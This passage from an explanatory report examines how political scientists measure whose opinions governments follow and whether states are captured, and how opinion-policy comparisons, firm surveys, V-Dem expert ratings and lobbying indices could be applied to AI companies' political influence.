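| 70% | (none) | 35% | 35% |

The trend disappears in the last column because the policies with little support among the poor are mostly ones the rich strongly support, and those pass more often. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and anyone who looked only at that column would wrongly conclude that the government ignores the poor.

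Gilens's data show much the same pattern. Across the 723 policies on which support differed between the 10th and 90th income percentiles, the estimated effect of support was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns allowed the two sets of policies to have different average chances of passing, the estimates became 0.33 and 0.31.

This does not prove that the government listened to both groups equally, because Enns's corrected method still showed both having influence when he simulated a government that listened to only one. The groups' opinions are too alike for these data to show whose opinion counts. When he treated the public as a whole, policy appeared to respond to both public opinion and business groups, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

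Policies pass more often when the rich support them more than the poor do, but Enns doubts that this shows an advantage for the rich. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting Medicare by $700 million. The proposal counts as one that the affluent favoured more, although more than four-fifths of them did not support it. Enns suggests that organised interests, billionaires or the politicians themselves may have wanted such policies. If so, the pattern would be evidence of influence by people or groups whom the polls did not measure.

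The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to Enns in a blog post, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated..."* (2026). He thinks that rich people have more influence, and that most readers had understood the earlier headlines as claims about relative influence. Enns replied that many people took the headlines literally, and that this belief could discourage them from taking part in politics. The two agree that surveys of the top 10% can't show what the very rich obtain. This makes the method less useful for studying AI, where a few very rich donors have supplied much of the campaign money, because a household with an income of $146,000 represents those donors poorly.

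Other studies disagree as widely as these do. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021) reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. On average, policy was closer to the wishes of the rich, but the results varied a great deal. According to WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?*, some studies found no difference between income groups, and others found that policy best matched the wishes of the poor or the middle class.

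The review also found a smaller gap in the United States than in other rich democracies. If private campaign money were the main reason governments favour the rich, the American gap should be among the largest. The comparison is not conclusive, because studies in different countries used different methods and several relied on the preference gaps that Enns criticises.

### Asking companies who buys laws

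Opinion surveys can't show how anyone obtained a policy. *Seize the state, seize the day*, by Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, instead uses a 1999 survey by the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which asked managers how far six corrupt practices, such as the sale of parliamentary votes and court decisions, had affected their business. Averaged across the six practices, the share of firms reporting an effect was 41% in Azerbaijan and 7% in Hungary. The main strength of this design is that managers who would never admit to bribing a legislator might still say that somebody else's bribe had hurt them.

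The survey identified captor firms through a question about unofficial payments that "firms like yours" made to influence new laws and regulations. In high-capture countries, captor firms grew faster than others and bought more secure property rights, which the state was not providing to everyone. In countries with little capture, such payments brought no comparable benefit. Large old firms with ties to the state tended to have influence without paying for it, and the firms that paid were mostly newer ones trying to compete with them. Bribes to get round existing rules brought no clear benefit anywhere.

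A low score can mean either that the state is clean or that somebody other than a company controls it. Belarus and Uzbekistan had some of the lowest scores, 8% and 6%, but both had authoritarian presidents who left private firms little scope to buy influence. The scores also rely on managers' perceptions, and a manager who has lost a contract may be too ready to blame corruption.

Nobody seems to have run a survey like this about AI companies. Its questions would miss most of what these companies are known to do, because donating to super PACs, registered lobbying and hiring former officials are legal in the United States. Researchers could adapt it by asking smaller developers, publishers and hospitals whether a rule had changed at a large AI company's request and what the change had cost them. Rivals have their own reasons to complain, so their answers would help identify which rules to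 investigate but would not prove capture.

### Asking experts to rate countries

The largest set of ratings comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It asks several thousand scholars and other country experts hundreds of questions, such as how freely journalists can criticise the government. At least five experts usually answer each question for each country and year.

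Experts use rating scales differently, so V-Dem also asks them to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries. If one expert gives an imaginary country a 3 out of 4 and a stricter colleague gives it a 2, V-Dem's statistical model treats the same pair of scores for a real country as agreement. The model also uses the ratings of experts who cover several countries, and it gives less weight to experts whose answers are erratic. It produces a best estimate and a range of uncertainty for each question. V-Dem then combines the estimates into indices that run from 0 to 1.

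The 2025 report counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. The 2026 report no longer classed the United States as a liberal democracy, mainly because the experts judged that the president was gaining power at the expense of Congress.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) questioned how far to trust such trends. It examined indicators that need little judgement, including how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are jailed or killed. On average, these had changed little over the previous decade, while experts' ratings had fallen. Experts may have become gloomier, perhaps because the news was full of stories about democracy in danger. Little and Meng also considered the possibility that leaders had learned to weaken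 democracy in ways the indicators don't measure.

Members of the V-Dem project replied that Little and Meng's indicators cover only a small part of democracy, and disputed that growing pessimism explains the trend. They have a good point about coverage, because a government can take over the television stations and still lose an election, and it does not need to jail journalists who have stopped criticising it. But Little and Meng identified a real weakness in V-Dem's adjustments, which correct well for one expert being stricter than another but are much less good at detecting a change of mood that all the experts share.

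Experts could rate the same imaginary countries every few years. If a country's average rating fell from 3.0 to 2.7 while its description stayed the same, the experts would have become stricter, and V-Dem could correct its scores for real countries. This would matter particularly for any future question about technology companies, because alarming headlines about AI could influence experts' ratings.

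### Comparing AI policy with public opinion

Most polls on AI have found that Americans favor regulating it. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. In a Gallup poll the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, found that voters opposed the moratorium by about three to one. In the NBC exit poll for the November 2026 election, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, as NDTV Profit reported.

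The table compares these opinions with what governments had done by then.

| Question | What most people wanted | What happened | Did policy match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state laws | No moratorium | The Senate removed it | Yes |
| Executive order against state AI laws | Probably no order, judging by the moratorium | In force | Probably not |
| Federal safety rules | Rules, even if AI develops more slowly | A voluntary accord and no binding law on advanced models | Mostly not |
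| State safety laws | The same | California, New York and Illinois passed them | Yes, though the first two passed weaker versions |
| Data centres nearby | No data centre | 43 cities voted for restrictions | In those cities |

Policy matched opinion on two of the five questions, or on three if the cities' votes count. With so few questions, changing one judgement moves the score by 20 points.

The missing federal law is also weaker evidence of capture than it seems. Gilens and Page found that proposed policy changes with 80% public support failed 57% of the time across all subjects. They also gave each proposal four years to pass, so by their rules a 2025 proposal could not count as a failure until 2029.

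With enough poll questions, a researcher could test whether AI policy differs from other policy in how it responds to public opinion. Suppose pollsters asked 40 questions, each on a specific AI proposal, and 80% of people supported each one. At the usual rate, about 17 of the proposals would pass within four years, and chance would usually shift that number by about three. If only 10 passed, AI policy would look less responsive than other policy. If 14 passed, it would be hard to tell whether AI policy was different. Even a low figure might mean only that Congress now passes fewer laws than it did between 1981 and 2002, so the researcher would need to compare AI with other subjects polled in the same years.

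Few existing survey questions about AI would meet the criteria Gilens and Page used. They included only questions that were specific about a policy, concerned the federal government and offered a clear choice for or against. The moratorium question meets these criteria. Questions about whether AI does more harm than good are not about policy, and questions about data centres usually concern local decisions. Gallup's question about keeping rules is not specific about which ones, and there were few binding federal rules on AI safety to keep. Someone who wanted only data protection and someone who wanted licences for advanced models could both have said yes.

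Wording can also favour one side. "Should Congress stop states from regulating AI for ten years?" and "Should the country have one standard for AI instead of fifty?" describe similar laws, and a majority might well reject the first and accept the second. Groups on both sides of the dispute pay for polls, so a study should use questions from pollsters with no stake in the answer, or average over several wordings. People also hold mixed views. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed a data centre in their community, although in an earlier poll more people thought data centres were good for local tax revenue than bad for it.

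Most people's votes depend on issues other than AI. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) lists the six main concerns in CNN's exit poll as the economy (39%), democracy (32%), immigration (14%), health care (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%). These add up to 100%, so voters were probably choosing from a fixed list that did not include AI. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most voters in an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 also named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue.

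CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important one. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A legislator may therefore lose few votes by ignoring the public on AI, whether or not a company is pressing them to. This gives AI companies more room to influence policy and makes their influence harder to distinguish from ordinary neglect of public opinion.

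Another problem is that companies can influence public opinion as well as policy. Gilens and Page concede that their method reveals little about elites who shape what the public wants. If chatbots persuaded most people to favour light regulation and Congress then provided it, congruence would rise. The experiments on AI persuasion suggest that such shifts in opinion fade within months, but a chatbot that people use every day could renew them. Anyone using this measure for AI therefore needs to find out where opinions came from, for example by comparing how the views of heavy chatbot users and other people change over time.

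### Indices of companies' political power

No published index seems to score AI companies on their political power, and the nearest ones measure other things. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades developers on their safety practices. The CPA-Zicklin Index scores large American companies on how openly they report political spending, so a company that spends heavily could still score well by disclosing it. Kaufmann's *State Capture Matters* works towards a worldwide measure of state capture, but it rates countries, not industries.

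The best model for an index of AI lobbying may be InfluenceMap, a research organisation that grades companies on climate lobbying. It collects their public statements, consultation responses and lobbying records, and compares their positions with the policies climate scientists say are needed. An AI index could record companies' positions in the same way, but it would lack a comparable benchmark. Climate scientists broadly agree on what limits warming, whereas experts on AI still disagree about licensing, audits and liability, so a company's grade would depend on whose view of good policy the index used. The index would also measure what companies asked for, not what they obtained.

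V-Dem comes closer to measuring power itself, because one of its questions is how far political power depends on people's wealth and social position. Each country gets a single score on this question, so a worsening score would not show whether AI companies, oil companies or a president's friends were responsible.

### What each measure would notice

Measures of a whole political system can easily fail to detect the capture of one policy area. Suppose pollsters have asked about 1,000 government decisions, 20 of them on AI, and 60% match public opinion, both overall and on AI. If a few companies then captured AI policy and only 20% of the AI decisions matched, the overall figure would fall only to 59.2%.

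| Measure | Capture of AI policy alone | Capture of the whole state |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion–policy comparison | Only if researchers score AI separately and have enough questions | Probably, but after several years, and not if the captor also changes opinion |
| Company survey | Only if it asks about AI rules and legal influence | Yes if private firms pay for laws, but probably not if a ruler is the captor |
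| Expert ratings | Almost certainly not | Probably, if courts, elections or the press weaken visibly |

The methods also differ in how early they can detect a problem. Expert ratings appear every year and change quickly after events such as a president ignoring a court, so they are the most likely of the three to register an attempt to seize power directly. They would be slower to reflect gradual disempowerment, in which elections continue and institutions look the same from outside while people's wishes matter less. The opinion–policy comparison is better suited to that because it is based on what governments do, but it would need the same questions, asked in the same words, over decades. Gilens's data end in 2002, and few people have repeated his study, partly because it meant checking what happened to nearly 2,000 proposals. AI could greatly reduce that work, provided researchers check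 a sample of its judgements by hand and don't rely on a single company's model to measure that company's influence.
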